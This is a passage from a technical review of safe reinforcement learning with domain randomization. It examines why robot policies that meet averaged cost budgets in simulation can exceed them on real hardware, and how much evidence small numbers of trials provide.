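- **Future cost is Lipschitz continuous.** A finite $L_C$ must exist for every policy, on the robot and in all the simulators. If a millimetre separates a hand that brushes past a glass from one that knocks it over, $L_C$ may be enormous, and without any randomness in the motion it may not exist.
- **The distance is finite.** No simulator may be infinitely far from reality for any state and action. As and colleagues consider this reasonable because modern simulators have already produced policies that worked on several kinds of robot.
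- **The policy has no memory.** The proof covers policies that act on the current state alone. As and colleagues state that their results extend directly to policies that use the history of the episode.

The paper defines $L_C$ with the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate, but defines $D_W$ with the 2-norm, which is straight-line distance. The proof needs the same norm in both places. Otherwise, the allowance may have to be larger by a factor of up to the square root of the number of coordinates. The two norms are equal when there is only one coordinate.

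### Close simulators and a broken budget

A small example by As and colleagues shows that a policy can be unsafe on the real system even when every simulator is close to that system. A robot starts at position 0, where it makes its only choice, between two actions. After one step it is at position 1 or position 2, where it stays forever. Position 1 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and position 2 gives neither.

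Let the discount factor be 0.9 and let $\varepsilon$, the largest allowed distance between a simulator and reality, be 0.1. A robot that reaches position 1 incurs a discounted cost of $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$, so the expected cost of an action is 9 times the probability that it leads to position 1.

| Action | Chance of position 1 in every simulator | Chance on the real system | Simulated cost | Real cost |
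|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

The budget is 5.4. Reward equals cost in this problem, so the best policy in simulation always takes the first action, which gives a reward of 5.4 and uses the whole budget. On the real system, its cost is 6.3, which is 17% over budget. For either action, turning the simulated distribution into the real one means moving a probability of 0.1 from position 2 to position 1, a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Each simulator is therefore as close to reality as claimed.

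As and colleagues attribute the unsafe transfer partly to averaging and partly to mismatch, but averaging does not affect these numbers. All the simulators have the same transition probabilities, so the policy's cost is 5.4 in each of them, and a worst-case constraint over the training domains would also have accepted the policy.

For this policy the bound gives the real cost exactly. The future cost is 10 from position 1 and 0 from position 2, and the positions are one unit apart, so $L_C=10$ (the other pairs of positions give lower rates). The simulators are wrong only about the first transition, and the start has a weight of $1-\gamma=0.1$. The allowance is

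$$\frac{0.9\times 10}{1-0.9}\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.9,$$

and $5.4+0.9=6.3$. There is no slack because all the misplaced probability moves between the two positions whose future costs differ most steeply, and all of it moves in the harmful direction.

The same construction works for any $\varepsilon$ up to a quarter, so even a very small distance does not by itself guarantee safety. But the violation shrinks with the distance. The real cost exceeds the budget by $\varepsilon/(0.5+\varepsilon)$, which is 17% for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 2% for $\varepsilon=0.01$. An engineer who could measure $\varepsilon$ could leave a margin for it.

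The example also depends on convenient choices. The state that earns the reward is the one that incurs the cost, and the budget equals the highest cost that any policy can reach in simulation. With a budget of 6.3, the same policy would have been safe. The proof therefore shows that such cases exist, but not how often they arise in robotics, which has to be measured. In their simulated transfer tests, As and colleagues report that simulated cost was too low.

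### Why optimization makes the error worse

Training selects for high reward within the cost budget, and a policy is more likely to appear to be within the budget if the simulators understate its cost. So even if the simulators overstate the cost of as many policies as they understate, training is more likely to pick a policy whose cost they understate.

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes and has a safety cost budget of 25. Route A earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 20, both in simulation and in reality. Routes B and C each earn 12. The simulators give route B a cost of 24 when its real cost is 40, and route C a cost of 40 when its real cost is 24. The errors average zero across the three routes, but training still rejects route C, the best safe choice, and selects route B, whose real cost exceeds the budget by 60%.

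In the example of As and colleagues, the simulators understate the cost of both actions by the same 0.9. The policy exceeds the budget because it leaves no margin, not because it favors an action whose cost is understated more. It would favor such an action if the simulators were right about the second action, so that its real chance of leading to position 1 was 0.5. With accurate simulators for both actions, the best policy would then take the first action half of the time, for an average chance of 0.6 and a cost of 5.4. With the first action's cost understated, the best policy in simulation takes that action every time, so the error doubles how often the robot chooses it.

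This problem gets worse as the training algorithm searches more policies. Suppose every candidate policy has a real cost of 30 against a budget of 25, and the simulation error is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5. Each candidate has a 16% chance of appearing safe in simulation. With ten candidates whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one appears safe is 82%. Reinforcement learning tries a great many policies, although similar policies tend to share errors, so the effective number of candidates is smaller than the number tried.

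Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for reward. If a policy is the best one for $n$ randomly drawn domains, its score on those domains is, on average, at least as high as the best score any policy could achieve over the whole distribution. The excess is the *simulation optimization bias*. Their example is a catapult that may stand on Mars or Venus. If the sample happens to include Mars too often, the chosen spring setting will suit Mars too well and perform worse than expected.

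This bias comes from having too few draws, and Muratore and colleagues show that, on average, it does not grow as the number of domains increases. With enough draws, it becomes negligible in ordinary cases. More draws do not reduce errors that all the simulators share. In the example of As and colleagues, a thousand draws would produce the same simulator a thousand times, and the policy would still have a cost of 6.3 on the real system.

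## Constraint violations in simulated transfer tests

A *sim-to-sim test* trains a policy in one set of simulators and evaluates it in a different set that stands in for the real robot. The engineer chooses the test dynamics, so she knows them exactly. She can lengthen a robot's torso without changing anything else, which is hard to do with a physical robot. She can also run the policy many times in each version to estimate its expected cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields (2026)* follows this design. Training randomizes masses, joint properties, sensor noise, control delays and sudden pushes, among other things, and the evaluation mainly varies the pushes.

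A policy trained with domain randomization that exceeds its safety limit in a test domain may not have met the constraint in training, even on average across domains. If it did meet the averaged constraint and the test domain was within the training ranges, the violation is due to averaging. If the test domain was outside those ranges, training didn't cover it, and the test can't show whether averaging contributed.

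### Five tasks with one changed parameter

Queeney and Benosman ran a comparison that comes fairly close to separating these causes. They used five tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks with safety constraints. In one task, a cart has to swing a pole upright. In the other four, a two-legged walker or a four-legged robot has to walk or run.

An episode has 1,000 steps, and each step has a cost of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The budget is 100, so on average a policy may be unsafe in a tenth of its steps. (The formal definition discounts cost, but with the discount factor of 0.99 that they used, no run could have a discounted cost above 100. The budget must therefore apply to the plain sum.)

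The policies were trained in three ways. Standard safe training used only the normal parameter values. Matched randomization varied the parameter that the test would change, and mismatched randomization varied a different one.

| Robot | Unsafe event | Parameter changed in the test | Test range | Matched training range | Mismatched training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Cart leaves its permitted stretch of track | Pole length, normally 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.875 to 1.125 | Pole mass, 0.05 to 0.15 |
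| Walker | A joint moves too fast | Torso length, normally 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.40 | Friction, 0.40 to 1.00 |
| Four-legged robot | A joint bends too far | Torso density, normally 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 | 750 to 1,250 | Friction, 1.00 to 2.00 |

The experiments used five policies for each combination of task and kind of training, each trained from a different random seed for a million steps. Each policy then ran ten times in every test environment. All three kinds of training used the same algorithm, CRPO, which has no Lagrange multiplier. CRPO estimates the policy's cost from a batch of stored data. If the estimate is over budget, the next update lowers cost; otherwise, it raises reward. With randomization, the stored data come from many domains, so the constraint still applies to an average across them.

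| Training | Policies within budget, over all tasks and test environments | Reward relative to standard training | Cost relative to standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mismatched randomization | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Matched randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |

The percentages are calculated over pairs of one trained policy and one test environment. The corresponding violation rates of 49%, 45% and 24% are therefore rates over domains, not over single runs.

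Matched randomization roughly halved the violation rate, raised reward by 14% and lowered cost by 28%, so in these tests the robots did not have to give up reward for safety. This is the clearest evidence here for ordinary domain randomization, since about three quarters of the test cases stayed within budget without any special treatment of the constraint.

Mismatched randomization barely helped, even though its ranges were wider in percentage terms. For example, it varied the pole's mass by 50% in either direction, while matched randomization varied the pole's length by only 12.5%. Equal percentage changes in mass and length need not have equal effects, but the result suggests that variety alone is not enough. The average cost rose by 2% while the share of policies within budget rose by four percentage points, so reporting only one of these figures would be incomplete.

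All three percentages depend on how strict the constraint is. Queeney and Benosman tried four levels of strictness per task and generally chose the strictest one at which CRPO still earned as much reward as an algorithm with no constraint. With a looser constraint, more policies would presumably have stayed within budget under every kind of training.

The percentages also don't measure how severe the violations were. Suppose a policy uses its whole budget at the normal pole length, and its cost rises steadily as the pole gets longer. It would then exceed the budget on every longer pole, which is half of a symmetric test range, even if the cost rose only from 100 to 105. The 51% for standard training fits this pattern, but also others. With only ten runs per environment, chance also decides some of the cases close to the budget.

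### How much of the remaining 24% is due to averaging

Matched randomization covered only the middle half of each test range. If the test values were evenly spaced, about half of the tests used a robot outside the training range. An overall violation rate of 24% could then mean 0% inside the training range and 48% outside it, or 24% in both. Queeney and Benosman plot the cost at every test value and shade the training range, but their summary table pools the tests inside and outside it. The 76% therefore doesn't estimate how often randomization keeps a robot within budget when training covered that robot.

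Another comparison in the same paper isolates the effect of averaging better. RAMU, Queeney and Benosman's method, trains in the normal environment and calculates what would happen if the robot's movements differed slightly from those observed. Two versions use the same set of altered movements, but one averages over them and the other gives more weight to the worse outcomes.

| Version of RAMU | Policies within budget | Relative reward | Relative cost |
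|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| More weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

Replacing the average lowered the violation rate over domains from 26% to 20% and the relative cost by about a quarter. This is some evidence that averaging makes policies less safe, but it isn't conclusive. The version without the average changes how training treats reward as well as cost, and the table gives no significance test for the difference. RAMU also averages over possible errors at each step, whereas domain randomization averages over robots whose parameters stay fixed for a whole episode.

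*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), which Queeney also worked on, uses the same five tasks, budget and test ranges. Its method again trains only in the normal environment. When it estimates future cost, it shifts the robot's next state by about 2% on average, in the direction that raises the cost most. The study also includes adversarial training, in which a second policy sometimes takes control and tries to cause unsafe events.

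| Training | Policies within budget | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary acts 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary acts 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The differences between the first two rows are statistically significant in all three columns (paired t-test, 5% level). Randomization was less safe but earned more reward. According to the paper, its lower safety is "likely" due to its focus on average performance. The qualifier is appropriate because the two methods also differ in coverage. Randomization varied one parameter over half of the test range, while the perturbations could alter any part of the robot's movement, which may explain some of the 11-point difference.

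This second study also doesn't independently confirm the first. Its figures for standard training and for both kinds of randomization are identical to those in the RAMU paper, so it most likely reuses the same trained policies. Each method's percentage is based on just 25 policies, five for each of five tasks. Testing them in more environments shows more about those 25 policies, but not how much the result would vary with newly trained ones.

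In four of the five tasks, the safer version of RAMU kept at least as many policies within budget as either kind of randomization. In the fifth, at least one kind of randomization kept more.

### Six tasks with parameters missing from training

Randomization did much worse in tests by As and colleagues, who used six tasks and trained with five random seeds. Four tasks came from the Real-World RL Suite and limit how far or how fast joints may move, or where the cart may go. In the fifth, PointGoal2, a robot drives to a target and incurs a cost for hitting vases, knocking them about or entering hazard zones. The sixth is the simulated race car from the previous section. The cost of a collision is the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a hard crash counts for more than a light touch, and the car incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside the track area.

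Policies trained with domain randomization exceeded the safety budget in the test environments of all six tasks, as did policies from nominal training, which uses one set of normal parameter values. SPiDR, which adds to the safety cost where randomized simulators disagree, stayed within budget in all six. As and colleagues also found that the domain-randomized policies had a lower safety cost in training than in the test environments in every task.

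The comparison scales rewards so that 1 is the best achievable in the test environment, and divides each cost by its budget. SPiDR's reward was competitive with the best achievable in four tasks: the walking humanoid, the running four-legged robot, the walker and the race car. SPiDR met the budget in all six tasks, so a safe policy existed for each, and impossible constraints can't explain why randomization failed.

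But the tests changed parameters that training had held fixed. In the table, a plus or minus sign marks an amount added to or subtracted from the normal value, and a multiplication sign marks a factor multiplying it.

| Task | Randomized in training | Fixed in training but changed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | Motor gear settings | Joint damping, × 0.6 to 1.0 or × 0.7 to 1.0 depending on the joint; mass, × 1.0 to 1.05 |
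| CartpoleSwingup | Motor gear, +0 to +5 | Pole length, −0.25 to +0.25 |
| WalkerWalk | Motor gear, +0 to +20 | Torso length, −0.75 to +0.75 |
| HumanoidWalk | Hip motor gears, up to ±20 or ±60 depending on the axis | Friction, −0.05 to +0.05; knee motor gear, −40 to +40 |
| QuadrupedRun | Lift and extension motor gears, × 0.75 to 1.5 | Torso density, −300 to +300; friction, −0.95 to 0; yaw motor gear, × 0.5 to 2.0 |

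(The walker's range is puzzling. Queeney and Benosman give its normal torso length as 0.30, and subtracting 0.75 from that would make the length negative. Either the two papers use different units or the table contains a mistake.)

For the race car, the tyre forces missing from the training simulator had the same effect. In all six tasks, the policy therefore met dynamics in the test that had never occurred in training. As and colleagues did this deliberately. They write that fixing mass and damping in training imitates both ignorance of the real robot's parameters and an imperfect simulator. Engineers often face this situation, so the tests are relevant to practice, but they mostly show what happens when training coverage is incomplete and are weak evidence about averaging.

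The measured understatement of cost supports this reading because it is a difference between two averages. The earlier policy, with a cost of 10 in nine domains and 160 in the tenth, has an average training cost of 25. If the test domains came from the same distribution, the average test cost would also be 25, apart from chance. Unequal costs across domains therefore can't by themselves raise the average test cost above the average training cost; the test domains must differ from the training domains.

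In the four tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, the randomized parameters had the same ranges in training and in the test, so the additional constraint violations must have come mainly from the parameters that training held fixed. PointGoal2 is a partial exception because training changed one motor gear setting by −0.2 to +0.2, while the test changed it by only 0 to +0.1. If the robot is less safe than average in that part of the range, the training average could have hidden it, so both this averaging and the fixed parameters may have contributed to the violations in PointGoal2.

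Six failures in six tasks may also be less drastic than they sound. When unsafe behaviour earns reward, CRPO lets cost rise to the budget, so even a slight change for the worse puts the policy over it. The number of failures therefore shows that the policies had no margin, but how dangerous the robot became can only be judged from how far cost exceeded the budget in each task.

The same caution applies to SPiDR's success, because As and colleagues drew the test parameters at random and compared only the average cost with the budget, whereas Queeney and Benosman checked the cost in each test environment.

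On a task where a cart must keep a pole balanced, As and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint in training. Their solver, SauteRL, adds up the cost within each episode and penalizes the policy once the total exceeds the budget. This is closer to a per-run constraint than to an average over runs. With domain randomization, the policy still exceeded the budget in the test environment.

### More recent tests

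Some newer studies combine randomization with a second safety mechanism, which makes it hard to tell what randomization contributes. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors (2026)* reuses PointGoal2 and three of the other tasks. Its method, SOOPER, starts from a policy trained with randomized dynamics and then continues learning in the new environment. Cost stayed within budget throughout this learning in all tasks. This doesn't show that randomization alone is enough, because SOOPER can also correct its behaviour with data from the new environment.

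*CBF-RL (2025)* uses a *barrier function*, a formula that here measures how much room an agent has before it hits an obstacle or wall. During training, a filter based on this function corrects dangerous actions, and the reward also depends on the function. The tests placed the agent in more than 1,000 random environments. In the paper's illustrated example, the policy trained with both the filter and the changed reward reached its goal with or without randomized dynamics, even with the filter switched off, while the other methods failed. That policy also lost the least performance overall when the dynamics were disturbed. These results concern general robustness and do not show whether an expected cost stayed within a stated budget, so they are not directly comparable to the percentages above.

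*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark, measures constraint cost quickly but mostly does not vary the dynamics. It has eight simulated tasks, each with three difficulty levels. The paper compares seven safe training methods and counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. No method was best in every task. The main comparison tests policies on the tasks they were trained for, so it measures whether a method can satisfy a constraint before any transfer.

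Tomilin and colleagues' work still helps in judging the transfer studies because they checked how many random seeds a reliable comparison needs. They found that confidence intervals narrow quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they chose ten. By that standard, the five seeds used by Queeney and Benosman and by As and colleagues are acceptable but not generous. Tomilin and colleagues' test of the constraint is also weaker than their formal definition, which requires the expected cost to stay within budget from every starting state. The test averages cost over episodes.

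A simple experiment could isolate the effect of averaging. Researchers would train a policy on a range of values, such as torso lengths, and confirm that its average safety cost is within budget. They would then measure its cost at many closely spaced lengths within that range, with enough runs at each to distinguish 95 from 105. They would also train a second policy on the same range, but require it to stay within budget at every length. If only the first policy exceeded the budget at some lengths, averaging would be the cause. Training time need not be an obstacle, since CRAX trains up to 200 times faster than comparable safety benchmarks that run on CPUs.

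## Constraint violations on real robots

A hardware experiment typically uses one robot whose exact friction and motor strength are unknown, and every run takes time and may break something. Hardware tests therefore rarely show whether a violation came from averaging over the randomized parameters or from an inaccurate simulator. But they do measure how much the robot that will do the work violates its constraints, which is what the designer cares about most.

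### A race car and a four-legged robot

Yarden As and colleagues compared two ways of training policies under a cost budget: ordinary domain randomization and SPiDR, which adds extra cost where the randomized simulators disagree. They trained the policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on two real robots. A remote-controlled race car had to drive to a target without hitting tyres along the way, and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow movement commands under a constraint on its joint limits.

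The policies from ordinary randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it on the real robots in both tasks, "dramatically" according to As and colleagues. SPiDR's policies stayed within it on the robots. Because the policies from ordinary randomization had met the budget in simulation, the cause of their violations must be averaging, incomplete coverage or both. As and colleagues see the result as consistent with their bound on how far simulated cost can understate real cost, but the comparison doesn't show how much averaging contributed.

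SPiDR's success doesn't settle the question either, because SPiDR also averages its cost over the training domains. It adds a penalty to that cost, which leaves a safety margin on the real robot. The hardware comparison didn't include a policy trained with ordinary randomization and a smaller cost budget, so it can't show whether that simpler margin would have worked as well.

On the car, the unsafe policies were also worse at the task. They often overshot the target, while SPiDR's more cautious policies drove more slowly and stopped in time. If a simulator models a fast car's motion inaccurately, the policy can both park badly and hit tyres, so driving more slowly may help with both.

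The Go1 result is more troubling for anyone who judges a policy by its task performance, because there was little difference in reward between the two methods even though one exceeded its joint-limit budget. Both lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and the real robot, and videos of SPiDR's policies show no noticeable loss in walking quality.

As and colleagues then repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm. The original experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a large store of past data. The repeat used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh runs of the current policy and keeps each update small, with a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the budget. Again, policies from ordinary randomization met the constraint only in simulation, while SPiDR's also met it on the robot. The violation is therefore unlikely to be specific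 to SAC. But the same research group ran the repeat on the same type of robot, so it doesn't show how often such violations occur on other machines.

Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. On the project's web page, As and colleagues say that the costs cover five random seeds with several runs per seed, so each method probably had five separately trained policies, and therefore 25 runs on the car and 50 on the Go1. They compare average cost with the budget but don't count the runs that exceeded it, so the violation rate over trials is unknown for both methods.

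As and colleagues also tested RAMU, Queeney and Benosman's method, on a real Go1. RAMU followed its commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. They used RAMU's default settings, and tuning might have helped. In their simulated tests on the Real-World RL Suite, RAMU had performed about as well as SPiDR, so good sim-to-sim results evidently don't guarantee that a method will work on a particular real robot.

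### What other groups measured on hardware

Several other deployments look more reassuring at first. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot drove between obstacles in a laboratory. Mestres and colleagues ran their constrained policies on the Unitree G1 humanoid and on a Crazyflie, a very small drone. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a robot that balances on two wheels and can jump. They set no cost budget, but they ended a training episode whenever a joint passed its position or velocity limit.

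| Robot | Randomized physics in training | Safety result on the real robot | Real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal (He and colleagues) | None described; some obstacles placed at random | 8.0% of runs ended in a collision; 99.2% of states passed a safety check | 500 |
| Humanoid (Mestres and colleagues) | Friction, pushes, errors in centre of mass and joint sensors | Successful transfer, no violation rate | Not stated |
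| Drone (Mestres and colleagues) | Thrust, drag, delays, velocity disturbances | Avoided obstacles and stayed in the arena, no violation rate | Not stated |
| Bicycle, indoor obstacle course (Jenelten and colleagues) | Yes | Two falls | 10 |
| Bicycle, forest trail (Jenelten and colleagues) | Yes | Wheel slip caused 20 of 67 classified failures | 79 |

None of these tests reports a constraint cost on the real robot and compares it with a budget. They show that policies trained with safety in mind can work on hardware, sometimes impressively, but they don't show whether the policies still met their training constraint.

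#### The Jackal's 99.2%

The Jackal study comes closest, because it has by far the most runs and its safety rate was almost the same in simulation (99.1%) and reality (99.2%). This rate is the share of states along the recorded runs that pass a collision check, not the share of runs that were safe. For each state, He and colleagues compute every action that the policy could choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They then pick nine of these actions, simulate the robot's movement over one control step and check whether it stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle. They note that the check tests a sample of actions and doesn't formally prove that the moving robot is safe.

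A robot can pass this check for most of a run and still crash at the end. In the real runs that ended in a collision, 91.0% of states passed. In the successful runs, 99.9% did. If all runs contributed equally many states and those without a collision scored 99.9%, the overall rate would be

$$0.92\times 99.9\% + 0.08\times 91.0\% \approx 99.2\%,$$

which is the reported figure. A safety rate of 99.2% is therefore perfectly compatible with a collision in one run out of twelve.

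Collisions rose from 1.7% of runs in simulation to 8.0% on the real robot, and the success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.0%. With 500 real runs, the 95% confidence interval for the real collision rate is about 6% to 11%, if the runs were independent. The simulated rate is less certain because its standard deviation across training seeds was 4.9 percentage points, so the nearly fivefold increase is a rough estimate.

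The policy was trained under a different constraint. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle had a cost of 1, and the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes was not to exceed 10. He et al. report average costs for the simulated runs but not for the real ones, so the published results don't show whether the policy met this constraint on the Jackal.

It is also a poor test of domain randomization. The simulated robot was a TurtleBot3, a different model from the Jackal, and the paper describes no randomization of its physics. The policy had to handle a new body, sensor noise and actuation delays without training on varied dynamics. Randomization might have reduced the collisions, but the study can't show whether it would have.

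#### The humanoid and the drone

Mestres and colleagues randomized the dynamics of both their robots, a humanoid and a drone. The humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground while squatting, and keep its base and head no higher than 0.2 metres while crawling. The drone had to stay at least 0.1 metres from obstacles and the edge of the arena. It flew to a hover point that changed every five seconds, while some obstacles moved at random and others came straight at it.

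The training method first computes an ordinary PPO update. If that update satisfies the estimated constraint, the method applies it. Otherwise, it looks for the nearest update that does. In simulation, this produced far fewer violations than unconstrained PPO. On the drone task, ordinary PPO with a penalty for coming too close to obstacles still produced policies that sacrificed safety for reward, and larger penalties made training unstable.

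The violation rates all come from the training simulators, where distances can be measured exactly. Mestres and colleagues report that the real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena. They don't say how many flights it made or how often it came within 0.1 metres of something, which would violate its constraint even without a collision.

Their mathematical guarantees don't fill the gap. The researchers state that the experiments didn't meet some of the assumptions, including the required number of simulated runs per update. Even if the experiments had met them all, the guarantees would cover only the environment in which the policy trains.

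#### The bicycle

The bicycle robot is the best documented case of failures on hardware despite randomized training. Jenelten and colleagues trained it to weave between four poles, ride up a ramp, clear a 1.2-metre gap, land on a staircase and come to a balanced stop within eight seconds. Cameras in the room tracked the robot's position, so the runs mainly tested control rather than perception. The policy succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and in eight of ten real ones, with both falls coming just after landing.

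The team had seen worse failures during development. If the robot took the ramp too slowly, its rear wheel struck the front edge of the staircase. The robot could still get up the stairs this way in simulation, but on the real robot the impact burst tyres and broke rims and, in some cases, the carbon frame. If the robot took the ramp too fast, it flew over the whole staircase and hit the floor with more force than its upper body could absorb, usually violating joint position or torque limits.

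The broken rims show a problem that neither an averaged nor a worst-case constraint solves. If the constraint cost counts only falls and joint-limit violations, it may be zero for a wheel strike in every training domain. The policy would then satisfy both kinds of constraint while learning to damage the robot. Designers have to know about a hazard before they can assign it a cost, and this team learned about wheel strikes from running the real robot.

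Outdoors, Jenelten and colleagues made 79 runs on a mountain-bike trail in Zurich. They left out ten runs from a day on which they stopped testing early, and two that ended in a controlled standstill. They sorted the other 67 by what went wrong:

- In 23 runs, the robot strayed from the trail.
- In 20, a wheel slipped and the robot couldn't recover, mostly in tight corners or on slopes that tilted sideways.
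- In 14, it hit roots, thin trunks or other obstacles too narrow for its terrain map.
- In 10, the map itself was wrong, for instance because tall grass looked like a wall.

The published traverse of the trail, 946 metres in all, combines six runs from the same set of 79. The robot did cover the whole trail, but the median run was only about 74 metres long. The list of failures is more informative about safety than the traverse is.

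Wheel slip is the failure most relevant to randomized physics. The team had worked on modelling ground friction and had chosen cautious friction ranges, yet slip still accounted for 30% of the classified failures. Dry gravel may have been more slippery than any surface in training, or it may have moved under the wheel in ways that no friction coefficient reproduces. The failure counts can't show which explanation is right or how often the robot would have slipped with a narrower friction range, though it could well have slipped more often.

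### Transfer without randomization

Engineers still have good reason to use randomization. Without it, a policy may not work on the real robot at all, and then the question of constraints hardly arises. In the puck-pushing experiment by Peng and colleagues, the policy trained without randomization never succeeded on the real arm, while the randomized ones usually did.

In simulation, Jenelten and colleagues found that policies for the bicycle performed about equally well with or without randomization in training, so judging by simulated scores alone would have made randomization seem useless. On the real robot, the team credits careful randomization, together with months of adjustments to the training track, with suppressing the slips and bad landings. Because they changed both, it isn't clear how much randomization did by itself. They found no clear benefit in real success rates from randomizing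 motor controller settings, so more randomization was not always better.

Randomization can thus turn a policy that fails outright into one that usually works, but the robot may still exceed its safety budget, as the Go1 did.

### Counting falls and measuring cost

Many robotics papers report that the robot didn't fall or crash. This is useful evidence, but it is weaker than a measured constraint cost.

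A fall may have little to do with the constraint. If the constraint protects the joints, a robot can bend a knee too far at every step and stay upright for an hour, with the damage appearing later as wear. In the Go1 experiment, a policy that exceeded its constraint budget would probably have passed a test of walking quality alone.

A fall is recorded once per run, as a yes or no, whereas a cost builds up over many steps. The drone's policy chooses an action 100 times a second, so a ten-second flight gives 1,000 distances to the nearest obstacle. Neighbouring readings are nearly the same, so they give much less information than 1,000 independent measurements would. But they distinguish a drone that always kept half a metre away from one that avoided a collision by luck.

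Suppose the cost budget is 25, and five real runs have costs of 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20, for an average of 15. If costs are roughly normally distributed, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the expected cost is below about 19, which is within budget. If she had recorded only that the robot didn't fall in any of the five runs, she could not have ruled out a fall rate as high as 45%.

The assumption that costs are normally distributed is strong, and for safety it is often wrong. Suppose the same robot also has a 10% chance per run of a crash with a cost of 200. Its expected cost is then 33.5, well over budget. But there is a 59% chance that five runs include no crash, in which case the engineer sees costs around 15 and wrongly concludes that the robot is within budget. Measured cost is better evidence about frequent small violations, but she still needs many runs to assess rare severe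 ones.

A low average cost also doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. In simulated tests by He and colleagues, the method with the lowest average cost (1.17) had collisions in 4.0% of runs, while their own method had a higher cost (1.52) and collisions in only 1.7%. The spread across seeds was larger than this difference, so the ranking might not hold up. A method could still have a lower cost but more collisions, because cost in that study counted time spent near obstacles, and a robot can pass close to many obstacles without touching any. A careful hardware report would give both the cost and the number of accidents.

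### What ten clean runs establish

The calculation for 299 clean simulated domains also works for real trials, as long as the runs are independent. Here the number of runs $n$ is given, and the engineer wants the highest violation rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a robot completes ten trials without a violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation rate per trial is below about 26%.

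| Real runs without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate over trials |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

The true failure rate may be far lower. Ten clean runs are not enough to distinguish a policy that fails once in a million runs from one that fails once in ten, because the latter still has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without a failure.

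It is much easier to show with a small sample that a policy is bad than that it is good. The bicycle's simulated failure rate on the obstacle course was 1%, but it fell in two of ten real runs. If the real failure rate had also been 1%, the chance of two or more falls would have been about 0.4%, so the drop in performance was almost certainly real. The size of the drop is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the real failure rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

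For the same reason, the tests by As and colleagues are stronger evidence that ordinary randomization can violate constraints than that SPiDR satisfies them. A few runs far over budget are enough to show that something is wrong with those policies on those robots, but so few runs could miss rare, severe failures by SPiDR.

Pooling runs from several policies gives a limit on their average fall rate, but an engineer will deploy only one of them. If SPiDR's record on the Go1 consists of 50 runs without a fall, ten from each of five trained policies, the table gives a limit of 5.8% for the average. Ten clean runs on the deployed policy still allow it a fall rate of up to 26%. If the engineer trains a new policy with the same method, it could be a bad one, and five good policies out of five still allow training to produce bad policies up to 45% of the time.

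The limits also apply only to the conditions of the test. Before the trail runs, Jenelten and colleagues raced the bicycle on a flat indoor circuit, where it completed 130 laps in a row, roughly 3.2 kilometres. Treating the laps as independent gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the failure rate per lap. Even at that limit, half of all runs would last at least 30 laps, or about 730 metres. On the trail, where the ground was rough and the robot had trouble seeing ahead, half of the runs ended within about 74 metres.

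## How the randomization ranges are chosen

An averaged constraint covers only the domains used in training, weighted by how often each is sampled. The choice of ranges therefore changes what the constraint requires, even if the budget and the robot stay the same. If the engineer adds many easy domains, the same average limit allows more violations in the hard ones.

### Which parameters, and how to draw them

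Engineers can randomize many parts of a simulation. Lee lists masses and inertias, friction and contact properties, motor strength and delay, sensor bias and noise, late observations and outside disturbances. Which of them matter depends heavily on the task, according to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026). If a policy relies on cameras, engineers typically also vary textures, lighting and the field of view. For their bicycle robot, Jenelten and colleagues randomized far fewer parameters than another recent project but gave them wider ranges.

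Some randomization is chosen to help training, not to reflect uncertainty about the robot. Jenelten and colleagues also gave the simulated bicycle a random initial velocity because this helped the policy discover stable forward riding almost at once. These episodes count towards average cost like any others, although the real robot may never start that way.

Lee advises engineers to set the width and centre of each range by measuring the important properties first and then randomizing only what remains uncertain. This is practical advice, not an experimental result, but it makes sense because an engineer who can weigh the robot has little reason to train on robots of four times the normal mass.

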